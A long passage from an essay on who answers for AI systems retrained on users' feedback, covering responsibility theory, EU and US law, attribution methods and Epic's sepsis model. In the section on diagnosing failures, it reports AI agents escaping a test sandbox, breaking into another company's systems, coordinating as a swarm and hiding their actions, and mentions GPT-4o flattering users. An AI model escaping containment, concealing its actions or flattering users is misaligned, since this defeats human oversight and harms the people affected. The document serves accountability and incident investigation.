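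Lower trust matters in practice only if it changes what people do. Suppose checking one of the assistant's decisions costs the refund shop $2 in staff time, and an uncaught mistake costs $40. A check is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 5%, because 5% of $40 is $2. Suppose also that the assistant is wrong on 30% of split orders and 2% of claims about damaged goods.

A clerk who has spent weeks correcting split orders might think that the assistant gets 40% of them wrong. Her estimate is too high, but she is right to check them all. If she also comes to believe that it gets 10% of damaged-goods claims wrong, she will check those too, spending $2 on each to avoid an average loss of 80 cents. Her excessive distrust then costs the shop $1.20 per damaged-goods claim. A more trusting colleague, who thinks that the assistant gets 3% of all claims wrong, checks nothing. He saves $2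 on each split order but loses $12 on average, so his excessive trust costs the shop $10 per split order. Her distrust would be relatively more costly if split orders were rare or checks were expensive.

The clerk wrongly applies what she learned about split orders to damaged goods, and an overall rating of trust or accuracy would not reveal this. In the weekly checks, the shop could ask staff, before they look up the delivery records, how likely the assistant is to be right about each claim. Comparing their answers with the records for each type of claim would show where staff trust the assistant too much or too little.

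## Who answers for a system that its users helped to train

In March a clerk at the refund shop overrules thirty of the assistant's refusals. The developer retrains the assistant on her corrections and several thousand customers' ratings, and releases the new version in April. In May the assistant tells a customer that her $300 refund is on its way, although the payment has failed, and she misses a rent payment while she waits. She asks who is responsible. The answer depends on whether she wants to know who caused the failure, who is to blame, who owes her an explanation or who has to compensate her.

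### Cause, blame, explanation and compensation

In the simplest sense, a person causes a failure if it wouldn't have happened without what they did. Customers who gave five stars to earlier false messages may have helped to cause a later one. A person is to blame if they could and should have acted differently. Those customers aren't to blame, because they had no reason to doubt what they read. An engineer who knew about the false messages and released the update anyway would be to blame.

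Whoever made the decisions or holds the information is usually responsible for explaining what happened, even if they did nothing wrong. Someone else may owe compensation. The shop owes the customer her $300 because she bought the goods there, regardless of who built or trained the assistant.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn in operation leave some harms with nobody to answer for them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

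1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose.
2. A machine that learns in operation changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
3. People often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
4. So for some of what it does, nobody can justly be responsible.
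5. Society can't do without such machines, so it has to deal with this gap.

With an ordinary device, the instructions pass control from the maker to the operator. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine has no fixed list of things it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias adds that the maker of such a machine hands part of its control to the environment, including possibly many users. On this view, letting users teach a system helps create the responsibility gap.

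The control premise is too demanding if it means control over each particular act. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor it will bite, but she can answer for letting it run loose. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point, but it is central to retraining, because somebody decides to train on ratings and somebody decides to release the result. The refund assistant's developer couldn't know which customer would receive a false message, but once the simulated booking agent had learned to claim success, the developer could hardly say that nobody had foreseen the problem. The responsibility gap therefore narrows as researchers and companies publish more failures.

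The prediction premise best fits a system that updates itself while it works. Many deployed systems instead learn in cycles, as Cursor's coding agent did, and are tested before each release, so someone chose to put a specific version into use. Matthias is right that tests only sample what a network has learned. Nobody can list everything it has learned by inspecting it, and this is still largely true of models with billions of weights.

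His premise about supervision concerns individual actions. He points out, for example, that if a machine diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would defeat its purpose. But a developer can have experts check a sample of decisions, or the training data, instead. And even if society needs adaptive machines, it may not need ones that adapt without anyone's approval. When a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the building's manager could approve new lift settings. If the traffic changes too fast for that, an owner who lets the lifts adapt without approval is accepting some unpredictable errors in exchange for quicker service, and can answer for that choice.

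Matthias also says he won't usually distinguish moral from legal responsibility. This makes the gap look wider than it is, because a duty to compensate doesn't have to depend on blame. He himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. His argument still holds when the developer was careful, the users were honest and nobody could reasonably have expected the harm. There may then be no one to blame, as in many ordinary accidents, but someone can still owe the injured person an explanation and money.

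Even when somebody is responsible, it can be hard to find out who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to assign responsibility after something goes wrong. Better records can help identify who is responsible, but they can't make an unforeseeable harm foreseeable.

### The moral crumple zone

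Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and cut corners on valve tests. Elish found a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software had misidentified the woman, and the car's own emergency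 braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Yet the safety driver was the one facing possible criminal charges when Elish wrote.

Participation in training could make this worse. The clerk's name is now in the training data, and a manager can say she taught the assistant. But she supplied thirty corrections among thousands of reactions. She didn't decide how much weight they would carry, never saw the test results and couldn't stop the release. Like the plant's operators, she was close to the system but had little control over it.

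Participation can also protect her if she can see what an update changed and refuse it. It is then fair to ask how she used that power, but the developer can't claim she approved something she never saw. A counterexample in Elish's article suggests that investigation matters too. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped most of the blame. Harm from retraining may also come to light slowly, which would give people time to investigate before they accuse anyone.

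Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them. None of the people involved had trained the system, so applying her idea to training is an inference.

### What a training record must hold

The argument that participation improves accountability depends on developers keeping records. If a developer records who taught the model what and who approved it, outsiders can learn more about the system than they could if its makers had trained it in private. They can't learn much about why a model changed if the developer retrained it on anonymous clicks.

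| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each reaction, with the output it concerned, the model version and the date | What the person was reacting to |
| The contributor's role and a coded identity | Whether a few people, or people with an interest in the result, supplied most of the feedback |
| The score or label the developer gave the reaction, its weight, or the reason for discarding it | Whether training used it as the person meant it |
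| The starting version, data and settings of each training run | Whether a rerun without certain data removes the fault |
| Test results, warnings and objections before release | What the developer knew |
| Who approved the release, and why | Who made the decision |
| Which version handled each case | Which update to examine |

The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows the value of recording decisions as well as data. OpenAI could report that it had put users' approval above its testers' doubts, and it accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly. Those facts help settle who was to blame, even though the exact cause remains uncertain.

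For the clerk, a record that named contributors but not approvers would be worse than no record, because it would give her managers proof of her thirty corrections but not of anyone else's choices. Detailed records also hold personal information, and staff may stop correcting the assistant if they fear their corrections could count against them. Replacing names with codes reduces this risk if someone other than their manager holds the key.

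### Why one behaviour rarely leads back to one person

Even a complete record won't usually show whose feedback produced a particular behaviour. Let f be how often the assistant pays a certain kind of false claim. The effect of a set of ratings S is:

effect of S = f(trained on all ratings) − f(trained on all ratings except S)

To measure this exactly, the developer has to retrain the model without S. Measuring each of 10,000 ratings separately would take 10,000 extra training runs. Training also involves randomness, so two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models.

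Measuring a rating's effect by removing it can also mislead. Suppose fraudsters supply 60 similar ratings, and the assistant starts paying false claims once it has learned from 40 of them. Removing any one rating leaves 59, so the assistant still pays the claims and each rating appears to have no effect, although together they caused the problem. One solution is the Shapley value, from game theory. It treats the ratings as if they were added in random order and assigns each a share of responsibility equal to its chance of being the one that starts the false payments. Since the 60 ratings are alike, each is equally likely to be the fortieth and gets one-sixtieth of the responsibility. If the ratings differed, an exact calculation could require a result for every possible combination of them, and 60 ratings have 2⁶⁰ combinations, or more than a billion billion.

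A quicker method estimates each rating's contribution during training. Let g be the small change that a rating makes to the weights in one step, and let ∇f be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the behaviour more common. Then, for a small step:

change in f ≈ ∇f · g

The product is positive when the two point in similar directions, and close to zero when the rating pushes the weights in an unrelated direction. But this approximates only one step, and errors can build up over thousands of steps.

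When a system learns from live users, an early rating changes the next version of the model, which changes the answers that later users see and rate. Deleting the early rating from the stored data does not remove the later ratings it helped to produce.

Tracing a behaviour to a group is more practical. The refund assistant's developer could leave out the data from the fraudsters' thirty accounts, retrain once and see whether the assistant stops paying false claims. Tracing is easier still when each user has a personal copy, or when the system stores lessons as written rules with their authors' names. In a large shared model, it is usually easier to establish who decided to train on unchecked ratings than whose rating caused the harm.

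### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. A private shop's refund assistant isn't on the list, so a hospital's scan-reading software is a better example. The Act calls the software's developer the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer".

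Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also mitigate any such feedback loops. For example, if the scan reader tends to miss small fractures, busy radiologists accept its reports, and the developer uses those reports as training labels, the next version will learn to miss the same fractures. The article also requires measures against data poisoning, where appropriate.

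A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment before release, and again after a "substantial modification". This means a change the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. The scan reader's developer could plan to retrain it every quarter on confirmed diagnoses and set limits on its performance. But the developer can't plan exactly what hospitals will teach it, so the protection depends on how well the developer's tests limit the result of retraining.

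Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A deployer does not take on these duties by rating an output.

As of October 2026, the duties in Articles 15 and 25 don't yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since late July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 43, which governs assessments, kept its original date, but there is little to assess until the postponed requirements apply.

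In the same law, the European Union rewrote part of Article 25 to help deployers that become providers. The original provider will have to give them technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining on users' feedback would count as such a change. If it does, a provider could have a reason to delay a useful correction to keep an old system exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

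### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets companies' obligations, but other laws govern compensation for injuries. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The Directive treats software as a product. This largely avoids Matthias's problem, since the manufacturer can owe compensation without being to blame.

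A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court has to consider how the product's ability to keep learning after sale affects that safety. The Directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's lift could not escape liability for an injury just by pointing out that the lift had learned the behaviour that caused it.

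Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a substantial modification within their control. Control includes being able to supply updates, and authorising or consenting to changes by others. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is treated as the manufacturer instead.

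The Directive also reduces the need to trace a behaviour through a model's weights. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant can instead show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court can then presume them.

Member states have to apply these rules to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December" to include that day. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 rules. But according to the directive's preamble, a product that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly supplied when the change happens, so retraining could bring an older system under the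 new law.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for things used only professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the customer who missed her rent would need to rely on her contract with the shop or on other national law.

### Change control plans for US medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers of AI medical devices can have the FDA authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device, includes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update.

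For example, a plan might let the scan reader's manufacturer retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 92% of fractures in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If an update met both conditions, the manufacturer could release it without asking the FDA again. If the update found only 90%, the plan wouldn't cover it. The plan also wouldn't cover teaching the software to look for tumours, because that is a different use.

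This resembles the arrangement in Article 43. The manufacturer has to show that each update stayed within the plan's limits, which creates much of the record an investigator would need. But a plan only governs permission to make changes, and American courts mostly decide who compensates a patient.

### Three cases

Suppose that radiologists at many hospitals mark the scan reader's reports as right or wrong, the developer retrains the shared model on their ratings, and the new version misses a patient's fracture. Under the EU rules, once they apply, the developer remains the provider and the hospitals remain deployers. The developer needs a new conformity assessment if the update was a substantial modification. Because the developer controls the updates, the patient can claim compensation from it under the Directive without finding out whose rating was wrong. In the United States, the developer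 has to show that the update followed its plan or obtain any new authorisation the update needed. A radiologist who rated reports without looking at them might deserve some blame, as might a developer that trained on those ratings without checking them. The patient's hospital may separately owe compensation for its own doctors' mistakes.

A hospital might retrain a private copy on ten thousand of its own scans. Under the AI Act, the developer remains the provider if it planned for local retraining in its original assessment and the hospital stayed within the limits. If the hospital went beyond them in a way that affected the software's compliance, it takes on the provider's duties for that copy. Liability for injuries depends instead on whether the developer authorised or consented to the change, so a developer could remain liable for a modification it allowed even if the hospital had become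 the provider. In the United States, a change control plan can include changes for particular sites, but it authorises the manufacturer to make them and doesn't license a hospital to retrain the device on its own.

The fraudsters who rated the refund assistant from thirty accounts are the easiest to blame, because they intended the harm. Matthias's gap doesn't arise for them, and the developer can show what they did as a group even if no single rating made a difference. The developer may share the blame if it took no precautions, since attacks on systems that learn from the public have been known for years. Neither of the EU laws helps the shop much, because the assistant isn't high-risk and the shop's loss is purely financial. The shop would have to sue the fraudsters or rely on its contract with the developer.

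If a similar campaign corrupted the scan reader and a patient was harmed, the developer couldn't reduce what it owed the patient by blaming the attackers. Under the Directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and someone else's act together cause the damage. The developer could try to recover the money from the attackers if its records were good enough to identify them.

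## Retraining after a failure

A court can make the scan reader's manufacturer compensate a patient whose fracture the software missed, but the software will keep missing similar fractures until someone fixes it. Likewise, if the shop's staff discover that the refund assistant has been refusing customers whose second parcel never came, refunding those customers won't fix the assistant. Retraining is one way to fix such faults, and the people who found them will often want to take part.

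### What a failure changes

Before a failure, a developer can't easily tell which of its operators' many complaints deserve attention. The best argument for involving the shop's staff in the repair is that, after a failure, they know which claims went wrong, roughly when the trouble began and what the customers said. But they have mostly seen symptoms, so their accounts are better evidence of what happened than of why. For example, they know that customers with two parcels are furious, but they can't tell whether the assistant never received the second delivery scan or received it and ignored it.

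Operators may also want to describe the failure in a way that favors them. A manager who started splitting orders without telling the developer would prefer to call it a fault in the model. Developers have reputations to protect too. According to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it. Excluding operators from the investigation would leave only the developer's version of events. It is safer to take a written account from each side before they confer, then check both against records neither can edit, such as the carrier's scans.

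A failure also tends to come with few examples. If the shop has 20 complaints and the updated model gets all 20 right, its true error rate on such claims could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that error rate would get all 20 right about one time in twenty. This is a serious objection to retraining on complaints alone. It has less force for split orders, because the warehouse records every one of them whether or not the customer complains, so the shop can find hundreds more. For a failure that has happened only once, engineers would have to invent variations, which would reflect their guesses about the cause.

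The shop can stop the wrong refusals within an hour by having staff decide these claims. After that, customers gain little from a rushed update, though people under pressure may still want to retrain at once to prevent more refusals.

Retraining too quickly can also destroy evidence. If the developer overwrites the old weights, nobody can run the failed version again to test an explanation. Storing a copy of the weights costs little, but it may not be enough to reproduce the refusals, because they also depended on the assistant's instructions and on an order database that changes every day.

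### Containing the fault and keeping the evidence

The first step is to stop the harm. Rolling back to an earlier version works only if an update introduced the fault, as when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. The refund assistant's fault came from a change in how the shop ships its orders, so last year's version would refuse the same customers.

The shop can instead send every claim about a split order to its staff. Suppose several shops now split orders and together receive 1,000 such claims a month, and the assistant gets 40% of them wrong. If a check costs $2 and an uncaught mistake costs $40, as in the earlier example, checking every claim costs $2,000 a month and prevents up to $16,000 in losses. Operators should be able to do this without the developer's consent, because an unnecessary check wastes only $2 and they can stop checking at any time.

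Before anyone changes the model, the developer saves the exact weights, instructions and settings of the failed version. The shop saves the conversations, the staff's decisions and the order records as they stood when the assistant read them. Customers can add messages or photographs that the shop never stored. Someone unlikely to be blamed for the failure should hold a copy of everything. These files contain personal information, so the shop should set a date for deleting them.

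### Finding the cause

At least three faults could produce the same refusals. The order system might send the assistant only the first parcel's scan. The assistant might receive both scans but have learned to stop at the first. Or the shop might have instructed it to treat any scan as proof of delivery.

Engineers can separate these causes by rerunning 100 of the saved claims through the failed version, changing one thing each time. They might first add the second parcel's status to the order record, then restore the original record and remove the sentence about scans from the instructions. If adding the status corrects most of the decisions, the model can already use the information and doesn't need retraining. Warehouse staff and customers can help without supplying training data. Staff may know that the second warehouse records its scans in a separate system, and customers can say which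 parcel is missing.

People outside the developer can also help diagnose a failure, because they may have evidence of it before the developer understands what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI did not realise its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

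Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and a staff member from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had access to only some of the company's data. The resulting 91-page report and a separate investigation by Redwood found that roughly 700 agents had acted as a coordinated swarm and had often tried to hide what they had done.

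The examiners' task was to understand what the agents had done, not to help retrain them. The shop's staff, by contrast, have an interest in the result but also know which refunds were due. If the examiners supplied the corrections, they would later have to judge a repair that was partly their own work. But a developer can accept an excellent diagnosis and still choose a poor remedy. METR's proposal for such investigations partly addresses this by having investigators assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the cause.

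METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, it also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Most of this requires the developer to have kept the failed version and its data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts sooner.

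Even a large internal review can miss incidents. Anthropic examined 141,006 test sessions for similar break-ins and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of sessions that contained a fourth, from January. It discovered the omission itself in August and has since engaged METR to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agreement lasts eight weeks and both sides must consent to any extension. Anthropic therefore keeps some control over how long METR can investigate.

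### Whether training is the right remedy

Suppose the tests show that the refund assistant receives both scans but ignores the second, so retraining could plausibly help. The developer trains a new version of the shared model, which handles 1,000,000 requests a month from all its client shops. The error rate on the 1,000 claims about split orders falls from 40% to 10%, which means 300 fewer mistakes. The error rate on the other 999,000 requests rises by 0.1 percentage points, which means 999 more mistakes. Overall, the update adds 699 mistakes a month, even though it mostly fixes the original fault.

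Let w be how much one mistake on a split order counts compared with one mistake elsewhere. Retraining pays only if:

300 × w > 999, so w > 3.33

More generally, let N be the number of requests, n the number in the failing class, Δ the fall in that class's error rate and δ the rise everywhere else. Then retraining pays only if:

w > (N − n) × δ / (n × Δ)

Engineers can measure everything on the right-hand side, but w is a judgement about harm. Refusing someone a $60 refund may well be more than three times as bad as sending another customer to the wrong help page, but it is not three times as bad as refusing another customer a $60 refund. The shops that split orders get the whole benefit of the update, while most of the new mistakes affect other shops and their customers. The developer should therefore ask both groups how harmful the mistakes affecting them are.

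The result also depends on how common the problem becomes. If more shops split their orders and the failing class grows to 5,000 requests a month, retraining prevents 1,500 mistakes and adds 995, so it is worthwhile even if every mistake counts the same.

A fair calculation compares retraining with the containment already in place. If staff now decide every split-order claim correctly, customers no longer suffer those 400 mistakes a month. Retraining could then save at most the $2,000 that the checks cost, but it would add 999 mistakes elsewhere, which at $40 each would cost almost $40,000.

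The benefit is also possible without most of the damage. The shop could add the one-sentence rule about checking each parcel's scan. Or the developer could use the retrained version only for split orders and keep the old one for everything else. The order record gives the number of parcels, so a few lines of code could sort the requests. Even if the code mistakenly sent 1% of the other requests to the new version, that would cause only about ten extra errors a month. But the developer would have to maintain two models, and splitting the requests works only when someone can recognise the failing class in advance. It would not work for a scan reader that misses fractures, because no record shows beforehand which ones it will miss.

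### From corrections to release

If the developer still decides to retrain, the shops' staff can supply the corrections. They should draw claims at random from the warehouse's list of split orders, not just from complaints. Two clerks could independently use the records to decide each claim, and a third could settle disagreements.

The developer then sets some claims aside for testing, because a model's performance on claims it trained on is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. Suppose the developer sets aside 300 of 1,000 claims. If the updated model gets 10% of those wrong, its true error rate is probably between 7% and 14%. That range is narrow enough to confirm a large improvement from an earlier rate of 40%.

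The damage elsewhere is much harder to detect. Suppose the update turns 0.3% of decisions from right to wrong and corrects another 0.2%. On 1,000 ordinary requests, it would add one mistake on average, which looks just like chance. With a conventional statistical test, the developer would need to run about 39,000 requests through both versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. When the decision is simply to pay or refuse, people need to judge only the 200 or so requests on which the versions disagree, because only those can reveal a difference. Other shops can help by judging the cases that come from their own customers.

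Small losses matter more when updates are frequent. A check for significant regressions, like the one Jackson and colleagues describe at Cursor, can miss losses too small to distinguish from chance. Ten updates that each added 0.1 percentage points of error would together add a full percentage point, so a developer should also compare each new version with one from several months ago.

Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from anything the tests missed, but the developer has to choose the stages with the failure in mind. If it gave the new version a random 1% of all requests for a month, only about ten would concern split orders. It would learn more by starting with one shop that splits many orders. At first, the new version's decisions could have no effect while staff compare them with the records. Then the shop could let it decide real claims, and would be free to return to manual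 checks at any time.

Finally, the developer and the shops report back. Staff need to know which of their corrections the developer used and why it rejected the others, and other shops need to know what might have got worse. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no warning of what to look for. Retraining affects only future claims, so the shop also has to reopen the old claims and pay the customers who lost money.

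### Epic's sepsis model

The best-documented case of operators helping repair a poorly performing system comes from American hospitals. Epic, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on records from nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital.

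According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's sepsis model sent alerts for nearly one in five patients, but only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Such models are usually judged by how often they give a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, and guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%.

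They suspected that Epic had trained the model to predict the wrong thing. It had learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss, so more data of the same kind would not have fixed the problem. A later University of Michigan article, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), reports that researchers there also suspect some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' existing suspicions. When they counted only predictions made before treatment began, the model's score fell from 62% to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

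The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. This variation is a reason to involve each hospital in repairing the model.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, so the study can't have prompted the project. Doctors from several health organisations helped Epic choose a new definition of sepsis for the model to learn. Their help in deciding what counts as the right answer probably mattered more here than correcting individual alerts would have.

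Hospitals can also train the second version on their own data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. Epic set the model's design, inputs and training settings. The group's staff matched each input to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits. They then ran it for over five months, storing its predictions where no doctor could see them, before considering whether to use it.

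*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same patients at four other health systems, all of which had trained the second version locally. The table includes these results and those of a test at Tufts Medicine, which used the second version without local training.

| Version | Where tested | Chance of ranking a sepsis patient higher |
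|---|---|---|
| First | Four health systems | 65% to 84% |
| Second, with local training | The same four | 82% to 92% |
| Second, with local training | Mass General Brigham | 89% |
| Second, without local training | Tufts Medicine | 86% |

The second version did better at all four health systems, so the overhaul probably helped. It is much less clear that local training was the reason, because Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis and the type of model, and had dealt with earlier criticisms of its method. Wong and colleagues had no version without local training for comparison. They also judged both versions by the new definition, which favors the version trained on it. The choice of definition can matter a good deal. Dutta and colleagues' results for one model ranged from 85% to 94% depending on the definition they used.

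The result from Tufts adds to the doubt, because the model did about as well there without local training. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the usual measure is generous, because it uses only each patient's highest score, although doctors see a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers tested throughout each stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the figure fell from 86% to 62%, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found 75% to 85% when they judged individual scores over 12 hours. Local training might explain the gap, but the two studies also covered different hospitals and averaged the scores differently. Tuttle and colleagues expect that local training would have improved their results.

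False alarms remain common even with local training. At the four health systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alert setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also concludes that hospitals need to test Epic's prediction tools locally, and finds that the tools as a group performed worse in real hospitals than in Epic's own reports.

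Local records reflect the hospital's own diagnostic mistakes. Under the new definition, patients count as having sepsis only if someone ordered tests and antibiotics for them. If a hospital's doctors regularly miss sepsis in a certain kind of patient, a model trained on its records will learn that such patients don't have it. Training on a hospital's records therefore differs from training on its doctors' considered corrections, which none of these studies tested.

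Many hospitals have not received the repair. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

### How much authority to give participants

In the most limited form of participation, people report a fault and the developer decides what to do. This suits people who see symptoms but can't check the cause, people with a strong interest in the outcome, and outside examiners who need to stay independent. It also suits a shared model that attackers might try to corrupt. But the developer can ignore the reports. It could reduce this problem by agreeing to answer each serious report by a fixed date and to publish its reasons when it rejects one.

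Participants can instead propose corrections that somebody else approves before training. This works best when they know things the developer doesn't, when others can verify what they propose, and when mistakes would affect strangers. The clerks at the refund shops meet all three conditions. But approval adds little unless the reviewer can see something the clerks can't, such as results from other shops. Reviewing also takes time. If the clerks propose 50 corrections a day and a reviewer can properly check only 20, the backlog grows by 30 a day, and the reviewer will be tempted to approve corrections without checking them properly.

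Letting participants change the live system is the fastest arrangement. It is reasonable when they have their own copy, when bad results show up quickly, and when they can undo the change before it does much harm. Hospitals that train Epic's model come close to this arrangement because they decide whether to use their own copy, but Epic's fixed design limits what they can change. They also need the silent test, because the harm from a missed case of sepsis can be irreversible. A hospital that goes beyond the maker's limits may take on some of the maker's legal duties. Cursor's programmers affect a shared model within hours, but only collectively. The company sets the reward and can block a release that fails its tests.

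One system can combine these arrangements. A shop that uses an assistant to handle refunds could change its own assistant's instructions immediately and propose corrections to the shared model. It would only report suspected fraud, since it can't see what the same accounts are doing at other shops. The shop should also be able to suspend the assistant, even if it can't retrain it, because a needless suspension takes up some staff time, while a bad update to the shared model harms customers of shops that never had the original fault.
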